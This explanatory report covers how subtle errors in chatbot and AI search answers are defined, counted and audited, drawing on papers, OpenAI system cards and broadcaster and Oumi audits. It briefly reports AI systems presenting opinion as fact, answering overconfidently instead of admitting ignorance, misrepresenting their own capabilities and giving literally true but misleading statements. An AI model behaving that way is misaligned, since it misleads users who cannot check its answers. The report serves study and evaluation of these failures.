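# Measuring harm from subtly wrong AI answers

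## What counts as a subtly wrong answer

A subtle error, or low-salience error, is a fault in an AI system's answer that a typical reader would not notice without checking. Chatbots and AI search tools run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge collections of text to produce likely continuations of what a user types. Their answers read just as smoothly when they are wrong. Computer scientists, psychologists, communication researchers and lawyers all study these errors and their effects, which are hard to study because the readers who could report the harm do not know that anything went wrong.

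A person might ask an AI whether antibiotics help with a cold. They do not, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. Most colds clear up by themselves within about ten days. The four invented answers below each have a different fault.

- "No. Penicillin, which Alexander Fleming discovered in 1929, and the antibiotics that followed it act on bacteria, and viruses cause colds." Fleming made the discovery in 1928. This is a small factual slip.
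- "Antibiotics probably won't do much for a cold, but it is hard to be sure." It is not hard to be sure. This is a hedging failure, here in the direction of too much doubt; an answer that sounds certain about something unsettled has the same fault in reverse. Calibration scores, which compare stated confidence with how often a system is right, try to measure it.
- "Some doctors prescribe antibiotics for a cold and others advise rest and fluids. It depends on whom you ask." This is false balance: two positions appear as comparably credible when the evidence strongly favours one.
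- "Most people who take antibiotics for a cold feel better within ten days." True, and so do most people who take nothing. The answer misleads by omission.

A fifth answer cites a nonexistent "Geneva Cold Protocol" under which the World Health Organization supposedly recommends amoxicillin for every cold. As a statement, this is much worse than the other four, but a suspicious reader can discover in a minute that it is false by looking up the protocol's name, whereas the fourth answer contains nothing to look up. A pharmacist would immediately recognize the error in the fourth answer, so whether an error is subtle depends on the reader as well as the answer.

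Omissions are hard for machines to catch too. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best single system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. In the seven that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information. This is only weak evidence about what people miss, because seven is a small number and the reviewers were not human.

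For *Large Language Models as Information Sources*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran six focus groups on vaccines, opioid use disorder and violence between partners. The participants, ten public health professionals and ten members of the public, knew their subject first-hand and thought aloud about answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI Overview. Besides false statements, they complained about exaggeration, oversimplification, missing details and answers that put the wrong things first. One professional objected to the advice to set boundaries with an abusive partner, which sounds sensible but can provoke worse violence. Participants also said that lists look ranked even when they aren't. Twenty people are too few to show how common these problems are, but a fact-checker going line by line would miss many of them.

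Once faults like these count as errors, the measured error rate depends on the review standard. *One note in three* (2026) examines three AI scribes, products that listen to a medical consultation and write the clinical note. Changing only the review standard raised the share of notes flagged for a fault from 28% to 97%. The paper also describes a vendor that published a 90.2% success rate, counting missing information as a defect only when it was major or critical.

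People also disagree about which true statements mislead. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, had human raters judge AI text for faults that included paltering (a literally true statement that misleads) and weasel words (vague qualifiers that dodge a firm claim). The raters barely agreed, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. An AI judge matched the majority of raters 70% to 90% of the time, and every time when at least 80% of raters agreed, but matching the majority is less reassuring when the majority is thin. Small slips are easier to define, but automatic scoring can miss them. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that metrics based on similarity of wording cannot detect a slightly altered number or date.

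### Careless speech

Three scholars at the Oxford Internet Institute have argued that errors of this sort do their real damage in bulk. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, call the problem careless speech and define it by form and content. The form is text that answers a factual prompt and that an average user would reasonably take as true. The content must have at least one of seven deficiencies:

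- factual errors or inventions
- sources that mostly represent one viewpoint
- missing context that a reader needs
- no sign of uncertainty
- no references
- references unconnected to the text they supposedly support
- inaccurate summaries of a source

The category includes more than subtle errors. In one of their examples, from August 2023, ChatGPT 3.5 got an author's birthplace wrong in a biography. In another, from December 2023, Bing invented an indictment of the former British prime minister Boris Johnson, an error that is hard to call subtle.

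In other respects the definition is narrower. It covers answers that express too little doubt but not those that express too much, so it probably excludes the over-hedged answer about colds. It also covers answers that rely on a single school of thought where there is a real debate, but it doesn't mention answers that present a debate where there is none. This false balance would count, if at all, as missing context.

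Wachter and colleagues distinguish the immediate harm of a reader coming away with an inaccurate belief from a collective harm that builds up over time. They give several reasons to expect the collective harm. Models favour whatever their training text repeats most often, so majority accounts of history and science crowd out the rest. People publish model output on the web, and developers collect web text to train new models, so mistakes pass from one generation of models to the next. Readers seldom notice an error, so few challenge it.

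The errors in the article's examples are real, but they come from 2023 systems and don't show how often current ones fail. The article argues that such errors accumulate, but it presents no new data and describes the harms as difficult to measure. It relies on related cases. Image-generating models got worse when researchers repeatedly trained them on a mixture of real data and the models' own output. A teenager in the United States who did not speak Scots wrote most of the Scots-language Wikipedia by swapping dictionary words into English sentences, and the entries got little scrutiny because they had so few visitors. In January 2024, ChatGPT produced accented English when asked for Scots. The Scots case illustrates how an unnoticed error might spread, but a person made the original mistake, and the link between those pages and ChatGPT's answer is an inference.

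Even the immediate harm depends on readers believing what they read, a premise that others have treated with caution. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) argues that users mistake how coherent an answer sounds for accuracy. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, thinks that fluency and an authoritative tone could make AI errors persuasive, but calls this speculative until tested.

Wachter and colleagues therefore propose a legal duty to minimise careless speech, binding both on providers of general-purpose models and on companies that sell narrower products. Providers would have to align their models with established facts and draw on diverse, representative sources. They would report to public institutions and civil society on how they do this, and consult local stakeholders on contentious topics. No single public or private body would have final authority over what is true. The University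 of Oxford's *Large Language Models pose a risk to society and need tighter regulation*, a summary for the public, adds openness about training data, as well as fact-checking and confidence scores built into the outputs.

They want a new duty because European law, as they surveyed it in 2024, mostly imposes duties to tell the truth on particular professions and public bodies. Under the liability rules that the EU was then negotiating, a claimant would have to prove fault, link the fault to the output and link the output to damage, which a reader who had merely picked up one wrong date could not do. The most promising precedent they found is a 2013 German ruling against Google, whose autocomplete function had linked a businessman's name to "fraud" and "Scientology". But the claim succeeded because the suggestions injured his reputation, and the court required Google to act only after learning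 of the problem. The proposed duty would go much further and would also need a way to tell whether careless speech had increased or decreased, and they say the harm is hard to quantify.

### Negligent falsehood

An earlier proposal, *Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021), uses a tighter test. It starts from lying, which societies restrain through social norms and through laws on perjury, fraud and defamation. Because intent is awkward to establish for a machine, the paper replaces it with negligence. A negligent falsehood is a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, where the AI system could feasibly have recognised this. The test does not depend on how much damage the statement does, although Evans and colleagues would deal with severe falsehoods first. It allows hedged claims. True statements that mislead fall under a separate, "broad" notion of truthfulness.

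The two standards sort the answers about colds quite differently.

| Answer | Careless speech? | Negligent falsehood? |
|---|---|---|
| Penicillin dated to 1929 | Yes | Yes, since the right date is easy to find |
| "It is hard to be sure" | Probably not | No, the claim is hedged |
| "It depends on whom you ask" | Only as missing context | No, the doctors described do exist |
| "Feel better within ten days" | Yes, as missing context | No, it is true |
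| Invented WHO protocol | Yes | Yes |

Under the stricter-sounding standard, the harmless date counts as wrong, but the answer most likely to send someone to a doctor for useless pills does not. The standard's advantage is that an auditor could apply it. Raters agree so poorly on what misleads that a regulator who tried to enforce the wider definition would spend a lot of time on disputed cases.

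Liang and colleagues instead use the model's own estimates. Their Bullshit Index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between the probability a model assigns to a statement and whether the model then asserts it. The index is near 0 when assertions follow the estimates or systematically reverse them, as in lying, and near 1 when the two are unrelated. It can separate an honest mistake from indifference to truth, but that distinction makes no difference to a reader who believes the answer.

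### From error rate to harm

Discussions of harm often fail to separate how often answers are wrong, how often readers notice and how much damage follows. Users seem to distinguish these fairly well. In *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), a study of people who use LLMs regularly, participants treated made-up facts as routine and harm as a different category of failure. One had asked about sterilising lab specimens and was told to use ethanol on frogs, which would have killed them. The error was severe, but it was harmless once the user noticed it. Almost all readers will miss the wrong date for penicillin, but it will harm very few of them.

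Noticing an error and acting on an answer also come apart. The experts in *EduPanel* (2026), who rated teaching videos and then saw an AI system's ratings, often recognised planted errors but rarely revised their own ratings. Reliance, meaning that a person acts on an answer or adopts it, therefore needs a term of its own:

undetected harm = answers × error rate × (1 − detection rate) × chance of reliance × severity

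The error rate here is the share of answers with at least one fault, and for simplicity each faulty answer counts as one error. The detection rate is the share of errors that readers notice. The chance of reliance is the probability that a reader relies on an error they missed. Severity is the average damage when that happens, in whatever unit suits the case, such as money, days of illness or marks lost in an exam.

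Suppose system A gets 10% of its answers wrong, and readers notice 80% of those errors. In 1,000 answers it makes 100 errors, and readers miss 20. System B gets only 4% wrong, but readers notice just 25% of its errors, so in 1,000 answers it makes 40 errors and readers miss 30. B makes 60% fewer errors than A but leaves 50% more undetected. Readers would have to notice half of B's errors to miss no more than they do with A.

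Readers could detect a smaller share of errors as AI systems improve, for two reasons. Developers may remove the glaring mistakes first, leaving those that are harder to see. People who rarely catch a system's mistakes also have less reason to check it. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* says that a hallucination gives the user "a reason to check the next output". Experiments on readers are needed to measure how far detection rates actually fall.

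The count of unnoticed errors doesn't settle which system does more harm either. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that readers rely on half of A's unnoticed errors and 80% of B's, because they trust B more. They then rely on 10 of A's errors and 24 of B's. If B's errors are wrong dates that each do one unit of damage and A's are misleading omissions that each do five, A does more harm, with a total of 50 against B's 24. A's users also had to deal with 80 errors they noticed, compared with 10 for B's users, and the formula doesn't count that work.

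Multiplying the average severity of errors by the average share that readers miss can give a misleading estimate of harm. Suppose half of a system's errors are severe, at 10 units of harm each, half are mild, at 1 unit, and readers rely on every error they fail to catch. If they catch 90% of the severe errors and 10% of the mild ones, the undetected harm is 0.95 units per error. The averages (5.5 units and 50% missed) give 2.75, nearly three times the true figure. If the detection rates are reversed, the true figure is 4.55, but the averages still give 2.75. An evaluator therefore needs a separate detection rate for each kind of error.

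The formula leaves out how long a false belief lasts and how far it spreads, and the collective harm that worries Wachter and colleagues depends on both. It counts a false belief once, whether the reader drops it the same day or teaches it for thirty years, and it leaves out anyone that reader goes on to mislead. If each misled person misleads 0.5 others on average, the total number of people misled is twice the number of first readers, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. If the average is 0.9, the total is ten times the number of first readers.

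## Counting errors in test answers

A chatbot's answer may be several paragraphs long and almost entirely correct. To measure its errors, testers split it into claims, which are statements small enough to be simply true or false, and check each one against sources. The claim-level error rate is the share of claims that are wrong, and the response-level error rate is the share of answers with at least one wrong claim.

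The invented answer that dated penicillin to 1929 contains five claims:

1. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin.
2. The discovery was in 1929.
3. Penicillin acts on bacteria.
4. Later antibiotics act on bacteria.
5. Viruses cause colds.

Four claims are right and one is wrong, so the claim-level error rate is 20%. A tester who counted the discovery and its date as one claim would get four claims and an error rate of 25% from the same sentence. The response-level rate doesn't depend on how the tester divides the answer into claims, because the answer contains an error either way.

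Both rates miss the misleading answer about feeling better within ten days, because its single claim is true.

### AI graders

People check claims slowly, so developers now use AI graders. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes its method most clearly in the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests. A language model with web access looks for factual errors in each answer, and OpenAI reports both error rates. OpenAI doesn't explain how the grader divides an answer into claims, so outsiders can't tell whether another tester's claim-level rate is comparable to OpenAI's.

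Grading is fairly easy with a verified answer key. For *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition in detecting AI errors, two annotators used such a key to check answers from 17 models. Their agreement ranged from 0.94 to 0.98 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Claims from open-ended text are harder to grade. For *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students independently labelled 200 claims from FActScore, a dataset built from AI-written biographies, and agreed on 73%. The AI grader, GPT-5 nano, agreed with one student on 76.5% of the claims and with the other on 77%. The paper treats this as support for using the grader, which is reasonable if the alternative is one student's labels. But the students disagreed with each other on 27% of the claims, and where a student and the grader agreed, both may have missed the same error.

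When false claims are rare, even a grader that makes few mistakes can distort the measured error rate. Suppose 20 claims in 1,000 are false, and a grader catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the true ones. It flags 16 false claims and about 20 true ones, so the tester reports an error rate of 3.6% instead of 2%. If a newer model makes half as many false claims, the reported rate falls to 2.8%, which is a drop of 22% instead of the true 50%.

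### Why the two rates diverge

Suppose each claim has the same probability p of being wrong, and errors are independent, meaning that one wrong claim doesn't make another more likely. An answer with n claims is then entirely right with probability (1 − p)^n, so the response-level error rate is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p, the chance that a claim is wrong, is 2% and each answer makes ten claims, 18.3% of answers contain an error. A newer model that cuts p by 23% but makes 13 claims per answer would have an error in about the same share of its answers.

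| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that are wrong | 2% | 1.54% |
| Claims per answer | 10 | 13 |
| Answers with an error | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Wrong claims per answer | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Right claims per answer | 9.8 | 12.8 |

The newer model's answers contain three more true claims each than the older model's, and the same number of false ones. That is an improvement only if the reader wanted the extra facts.

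Something like this happened with GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reported that the model's claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct", but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI's explanation is that GPT-5.5 tends to make more claims per response than GPT-5.4. If GPT-5.4 made ten claims per answer, the formula gives about 12.5 for GPT-5.5, whether GPT-5.4 got 2% or 10% of its claims wrong.

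That calculation assumes OpenAI meant 23% fewer wrong claims, but OpenAI wrote that claims were 23% more likely to be correct. That is possible only if no more than about 81% were correct before, because 81% times 1.23 is about 100%. The questions were hard, so the starting rate could have been that low, but OpenAI's text doesn't include the absolute rates needed to check.

The independence assumption is also doubtful. A model that confuses two people with the same name will probably get the birthplace, the employer and the career wrong too. With a claim-level error rate of 2%, the share of ten-claim answers containing an error could range from 2%, if every bad answer were wrong in all ten claims, to 20%, if no answer had more than one error. Assuming independence gives 18.3%, which is near the top of that range, so the formula will usually overestimate how many answers are affected.

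A developer can improve either rate without making a model more accurate. Adding ten obvious truths to an answer with one error in ten claims lowers the claim-level rate from 10% to 5% without removing the error. Giving shorter answers or declining to answer lowers the response-level rate, though some calibration tests account for declined answers. OpenAI's August 2025 results for GPT-5 are useful because they also include the number of correct claims per response. The version called gpt-5-thinking made 7.2, slightly fewer than the 7.7 of its predecessor o3, but the share of wrong claims fell from 12.7% to 4.5%, which is too large a drop to be explained by saying less.

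### Which questions to ask

Those GPT-5 figures came from people's real conversations with ChatGPT, with web browsing switched on. OpenAI also found that 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's responses had at least one major incorrect claim, compared with 22% for o3.

Counting only major errors makes a large difference here. If errors were independent, a claim-level rate of 4.5% would put at least one error in roughly 29% of answers of that length. Part of the gap between 29% and 4.8% is probably due to clustering. The rest would be answers with only minor errors, which are not counted. Those minor errors presumably include many subtle ones, such as a date off by a year.

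OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) covers GPT-5.2 and also counts only major errors. With browsing, GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate of factual errors, which OpenAI calls hallucinations, was below 1% in each of five areas, including tax, law and current events. OpenAI doesn't specify which of the two rates this is. If it is the claim-level rate, up to 10% of ten-claim answers could contain an error.

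In 2026 OpenAI turned to harder questions. In May it tested GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets: typical fact-heavy conversations, conversations users had flagged for errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. It counted every factual error, major or minor. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers an August update, reports results on the same three sets. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's were over 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions but only about 30% lower on the other two sets.

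Hard questions produce more errors, which makes differences between models easier to see. But error rates on these questions don't measure how often an ordinary user gets a wrong answer, and OpenAI warns against reading them that way. The older production samples were better for estimating that, although their response-level rate left out minor errors.

### Errors that users flagged

OpenAI reported factuality for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model of September 2026, only on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes removing identifying details from these conversations, then measuring whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The gains were largest when the model was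 set to answer quickly with little reasoning.

Users can flag only the errors they notice, so a test set built from flagged errors contains few subtle ones. Suppose a model makes 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and users flag 80 of the obvious errors and 10 of the subtle ones. Subtle errors are half of the total but only 11% of the flagged set. If a new model repeats one in ten of the obvious errors, flagged or not, and all of the subtle ones, it repeats 20% of the flagged errors but 55% of all the errors.

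| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged errors | 90 | 18 | −80% |
| All errors | 200 | 110 | −45% |
| Errors users don't notice | 110 | 92 | −16% |

The developer would see an 80% improvement, while the errors that users fail to notice would hardly have decreased.

Counting any error in the new answers reduces this problem, because the grader can find mistakes that no user spotted. But the conversations still come from people who knew enough, or checked enough, to catch an error, so the set will rarely include someone who asked about an unfamiliar subject and believed the answer.

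The flagged set may also favour newer models, because it consists of conversations in which earlier models went wrong. If the comparison model produced some of those wrong answers, it starts at a disadvantage. OpenAI doesn't say which models produced them.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that on flagged conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol made only "slightly fewer" errors than GPT-5.5 but repeated the flagged errors significantly less often. This result fits both worries. We would expect it if noticeable errors were disappearing faster than the rest, but it could also be partly luck, since a model that gives a wrong answer once may well give a right one the next time.

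### A score that moved

Published rates can also change from one day to the next. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page for Astra for Fortune. On September 3, 2026, the page listed hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By late that afternoon the figures had dropped to 2% and 9.4%, and by the following evening the original figures were back. Astra's rate was 66% below Sol's in the original version and 79% below it in the changed one.

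OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the version of the model, the software around it and the run. A few points is a lot for a rate of 4.2%. OpenAI didn't explain which of these factors had changed the hallucination score. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained to Forlini that the system card didn't include the number of test items. With 200 questions, the margin of sampling error around 4.2% would be about 2.8 percentage points either way, and with 5,000 about 0.6.

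The score may not measure wrong facts. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists it among the alignment results as an "internal hallucination benchmark" but doesn't define it. The same page describes a test in which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities. This could well be the same test, since 12.2 divided by 4.2 is 2.9. If so, the 4.2% has little to do with whether Astra gets dates right.

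By late November, *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's index of system cards, listed updates for other GPT-6 models, so anyone quoting an OpenAI error rate should give the model and the month.

### Asking the same question ten times

Most tests score one answer to each question, although a model may answer differently the next time. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) took 719 hypotheses from 127 business research articles and asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether each one was true or false. In *AI gets a D*, Washington State University's press release about the study, Cicek recalls that ChatGPT called several hypotheses true five times and false five times.

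In mid-2025 the model was GPT-5 mini, and 80% of its answers matched the published findings. It was right all ten times on 72.9% of the hypotheses, wrong all ten times on 13.9%, and changed its answer on the other 13.2%. The hypotheses it got wrong every time accounted for about 70% of all the wrong answers. Cicek and colleagues call the consistency poor because more than a quarter of the hypotheses got at least one wrong answer, but the model was perfectly consistent on about half of those.

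The paper advises managers to repeat a question and compare the answers, but this reveals only the unstable errors, and the stable ones were more common. Two colleagues who compare notes will also miss a stable error, because they will both have the same wrong answer. The share of hypotheses that the model got wrong all ten times was no lower than in the study's 2024 run with GPT-3.5.

The 80% score is less impressive than it looks. GPT-5 mini was right about only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the research had not supported, because it strongly tended to answer "true". Together, the two figures imply that the research had supported at least 76% of the hypotheses, so a program that always answered "true" would have scored at least 76%.

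As the paper acknowledges, a hypothesis that one study failed to support may still be true, so the answer key may count some correct answers as stable errors. The test also covers only one small model and one kind of question. *Jagged competencies*, which is a little broader, reports significant variation in reliability and consistency among ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral over fifteen weeks of identical prompts on the same material.

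### What graders miss

All the rates that rely on an AI grader leave out the errors the grader overlooks. One way to measure how many errors an AI overlooks is to plant some and count how many it finds. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Many were subtle. For example, one changed a speed-up from 2.25 times to 2.5 times in one place but left the original figure in the results section.

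Two AI models reviewed the papers and found 12.1% of the errors. A one-sentence instruction to verify the papers' statements raised this to 22.2%. Under the ordinary instructions, one of the models caught around 70% of the invalid statistical claims, but neither caught any reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy "degrades" with depth when the tables show it improving. Half of the reviews based on text alone described figures that the models had not received.

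The models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, are much weaker than the best current systems, and their task was to review papers, which differs somewhat from checking claims with web access. Stronger models do better. In Litvak's test on psychology papers, the best single system caught 71 of 100 planted errors. The papers and errors were different, so the gap between 22% and 71% isn't a reliable measure of progress. Still, a grader that missed 29% of errors and raised no false alarms would measure a true error rate of 2% as 1.4%.

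Neither test gave its planted errors to human readers, so it is unknown how far graders and people miss the same ones. They probably differ on small facts, because a grader with web access can look up the year of Fleming's discovery in seconds and hardly any reader will bother. Both are likely to have trouble with missing information. A grader may also accept a mistake that many web pages repeat, and readers who check online would find the same pages.

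Researchers could measure how many errors both the grader and readers miss by planting errors in ordinary chatbot answers and giving the answers to both. Suppose the grader misses 30% of the errors and readers miss 50%. If their misses are unrelated, 15% of the errors get past both. If readers miss every error the grader misses, the figure is 30%, and those errors wouldn't show up in the developer's error rate or users' complaints.

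## Audits of AI products in public use

In an audit, people outside the company type realistic questions into the chatbot or search page that the public uses, and experts grade the answers. This tests the finished product, including its web search, choice of sources and default settings, whereas OpenAI tests its own models on questions it chooses, with an AI grader. Human graders can also catch slanted summaries and missing facts that a claim-by-claim check would miss.

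Auditors have little control over what they test, because companies change live products without warning. Around February 2, 2026, while States United was auditing answers to voters' questions for *AI and Elections*, Google's AI search began replacing written summaries with lists of links, most noticeably on election questions. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites for reliability, tells readers in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* to expect different answers if they repeat one of its audits weeks later. Other people can regrade the saved answers but can't run the same test again.

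### The broadcasters' study

In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a BBC-led audit of how AI assistants handle the news. In the audit, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", came from real searches. The broadcasters collected the answers between May 24 and June 10, 2025, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now long out of date.

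Without knowing which assistant had written an answer, 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers to the shared questions and 353 to extra local ones. They used five criteria:

- accuracy, including the accuracy of direct quotes
- sourcing, meaning whether the cited sources support the claims
- whether the answer separates opinion from fact
- editorialising, meaning that the assistant adds a judgement which readers might attribute to the broadcaster
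- context, meaning whether a non-expert gets enough information to understand the answer

An answer could have no issues, some issues or significant issues on each criterion. A significant inaccuracy was one that could materially mislead the reader.

Of the answers to the shared questions, 45% had at least one significant issue. Significant issues were most common in sourcing (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%). When milder issues are included, 81% of answers had some fault. The EBU press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) gives 45% as the share of answers that misrepresent news. This overstates the result, because an answer with no direct links counted as having a significant sourcing issue even if everything in it was true.

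The table shows how the four assistants compare. The two columns on facts leave out the separate grade for quotes.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Facts, significant | Facts, minor | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 36% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 32% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 29% | 10% |

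Gemini looks far worse than the other assistants because of its sourcing. The share of answers with a significant issue falls from 45% to about 34% when Gemini is excluded. The design of the test may be partly to blame. The journalists began every question by asking the assistant to use their own broadcaster's sources where possible, and Gemini often responded with phrases like "according to RTVE" without linking to RTVE. The EBU suspects that the request caused this. Few ordinary users make such a request, so Gemini's 72% rate of sourcing problems probably overstates how often they would have encountered these problems.

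Gemini had the fewest significant factual inaccuracies but the largest number of minor ones. Most wrong dates and slightly wrong numbers would be classed as minor. Across all four assistants, 31% of answers had only minor inaccuracies and 17% had significant ones. The study's best-known figure, 45%, includes an answer with a minor inaccuracy only if it also had a larger fault, so it leaves out many subtle errors.

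The BBC had run a smaller audit of the same assistants in December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of answers in the BBC's samples with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, that drop is probably too large to be due to chance, but the fall in accuracy problems from 31% to 25% could be. The first round also used paid versions of some assistants, which should have improved its results, but it included more questions about breaking news, which are hard for assistants to answer well.

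The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters. Each broadcaster graded about 120 answers per language, so the margin of sampling error is around nine points, too small to explain the whole gap. Either the assistants did worse in some languages or some journalists graded more strictly. The EBU briefed the graders and checked their work, but doesn't say how often two journalists gave the same answer the same grade. The graders' employers also have an interest in the outcome, since they want more control over how AI companies use their journalism.

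### Faults that a fact-check can miss

The EBU published the study alongside *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a guide to the kinds of faults the journalists found. Some are obvious, such as links to pages that don't exist, but most readers would miss others.

Missing context can make a correct number misleading. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. The source had recorded 219 events but studied only 29 of them in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. ChatGPT's answer implies a share of 11%, but the share among the events studied was 86%. In another answer, ChatGPT reported seven cases of bird flu "in the UK and Europe", though the figure was for the UK alone.

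Assistants also gave opinion as fact. When asked how President Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot presented the White House's explanation as undisputed, although several economists had rejected it. Copilot also described NATO membership as the best security guarantee in modern history, repeating a politician's words from an interview.

The toolkit treats an overconfident tone as a separate fault. The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, and a BBC journalist complained that they filled gaps with explanation where a good reporter would have admitted that nobody knew. When Perplexity found nothing on the website of Georgia's public broadcaster about Elon Musk making a Nazi salute, it concluded that, according to the broadcaster, Musk had not made one.

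These faults were expensive to find. Journalists told EBU that checking a single answer could take several hours, which hardly any reader would spend.

EBU wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but a repeat had probably not appeared by July 2026, when Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures. Forum AI, an evaluation company, has since run a larger audit of news answers, described in *Introducing NewsBench*. Experts judged 12,542 answers from four chatbots and found 90% of the answers about the US midterm elections flawed. A flaw could be a factual error, a clear partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of the election answers contained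 a factual error. More than half of the election answers were therefore flawed only in their slant or sources, which may be a serious problem but isn't what most people would understand by a wrong answer.

### Google's AI Overviews

Google puts AI-written summaries called AI Overviews above many of its search results. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports that they have 2.5 billion monthly users, many of whom did not choose to ask an AI.

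At the request of The New York Times, the startup Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google upgraded them from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Oumi ran 4,326 searches each time, using questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of factual questions. Its software searched Google for each question, saved the overview and downloaded the cited pages. If no overview appeared, it tried again several times. GPT-5 then judged whether the answer was correct, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, judged whether the sources supported each sentence.

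Google's AI Overviews were right 85% of the time in October and 91% in February. Several of the mistakes were subtle. Google dated the opening of the Bob Marley Museum to 1987 instead of 1986, citing a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page with conflicting information (The Decoder, *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*). It also gave the right age at death for Dick Drago but the wrong date of death (Search Engine Land, *Google AI Overviews*). If the question was about his age, SimpleQA would mark that answer as correct, because it scores only the fact the question asks for.

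Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the analysis had "serious holes". Google objects that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and that its questions don't resemble what people search for. The first objection could matter a lot at this level of accuracy. If 3% of the answer key were wrong, a perfect system would score 97%, and a third of the 9% of answers marked wrong could be correct. On the second objection, The Decoder notes that OpenAI built SimpleQA from questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, so the error rate is bound to be higher than on ordinary questions. Neither objection explains much of the improvement from 85% to 91%, since both tests used the same questions.

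### How many errors an hour?

Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year. If 9% of them produced a wrong answer, that would be 450 billion errors a year, or about 51 million an hour. On this basis, Search Engine Land reported "tens of millions" of errors an hour.

The calculation assumes that every search shows an overview, but some don't, and Google doesn't publish the share that do. When EBU considered testing the overviews in 2025, they were missing for most of its news questions. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), they appeared for 27 of 30 questions. Oumi's test can't be used to estimate the share, because its software searched again when no overview came up. In *Google AI Overviews*, Chandler (2026) assumed a share of 50%, which gives 225 billion errors a year, or 26 million an hour.

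It also assumes that Google does as badly on everyday searches as on a hard quiz. Many people type the name of a website or look up a fact that hundreds of pages agree on. The lower error rates in this table are guesses, but they show how much the result depends on the error rate.

| Searches with an overview | Overviews that are wrong | Errors per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9% | 51 million |
| 50% | 9% | 26 million |
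| 50% | 2% | 5.7 million |
| 25% | 1% | 1.4 million |

Even the last row amounts to 12.5 billion errors a year. The true number could also be higher than the lower rows suggest, because SimpleQA doesn't test for omissions. *Does the Citation Matter?* cites an audit of overviews on baby care and pregnancy in which the vast majority left out basic medical safeguards.

### Right answers with the wrong sources

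Accuracy rose, but sourcing got worse. Oumi calls an answer ungrounded when the pages it cites don't fully support it, whether or not it is true. The share of correct answers that were ungrounded rose from 37% in October to 56% in February, so the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%. Oumi itself counted 39% of the February overviews as "fully trustworthy".

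An ungrounded answer can be true, in which case the lack of support doesn't harm someone who reads only the overview. But a reader who opens the sources can't confirm the answer or easily tell it from an error. Oumi's software extracted the passage that each citation pointed to. If HallOumi++ was given only that passage, it would have missed support elsewhere on the page, which would make the 56% figure too high.

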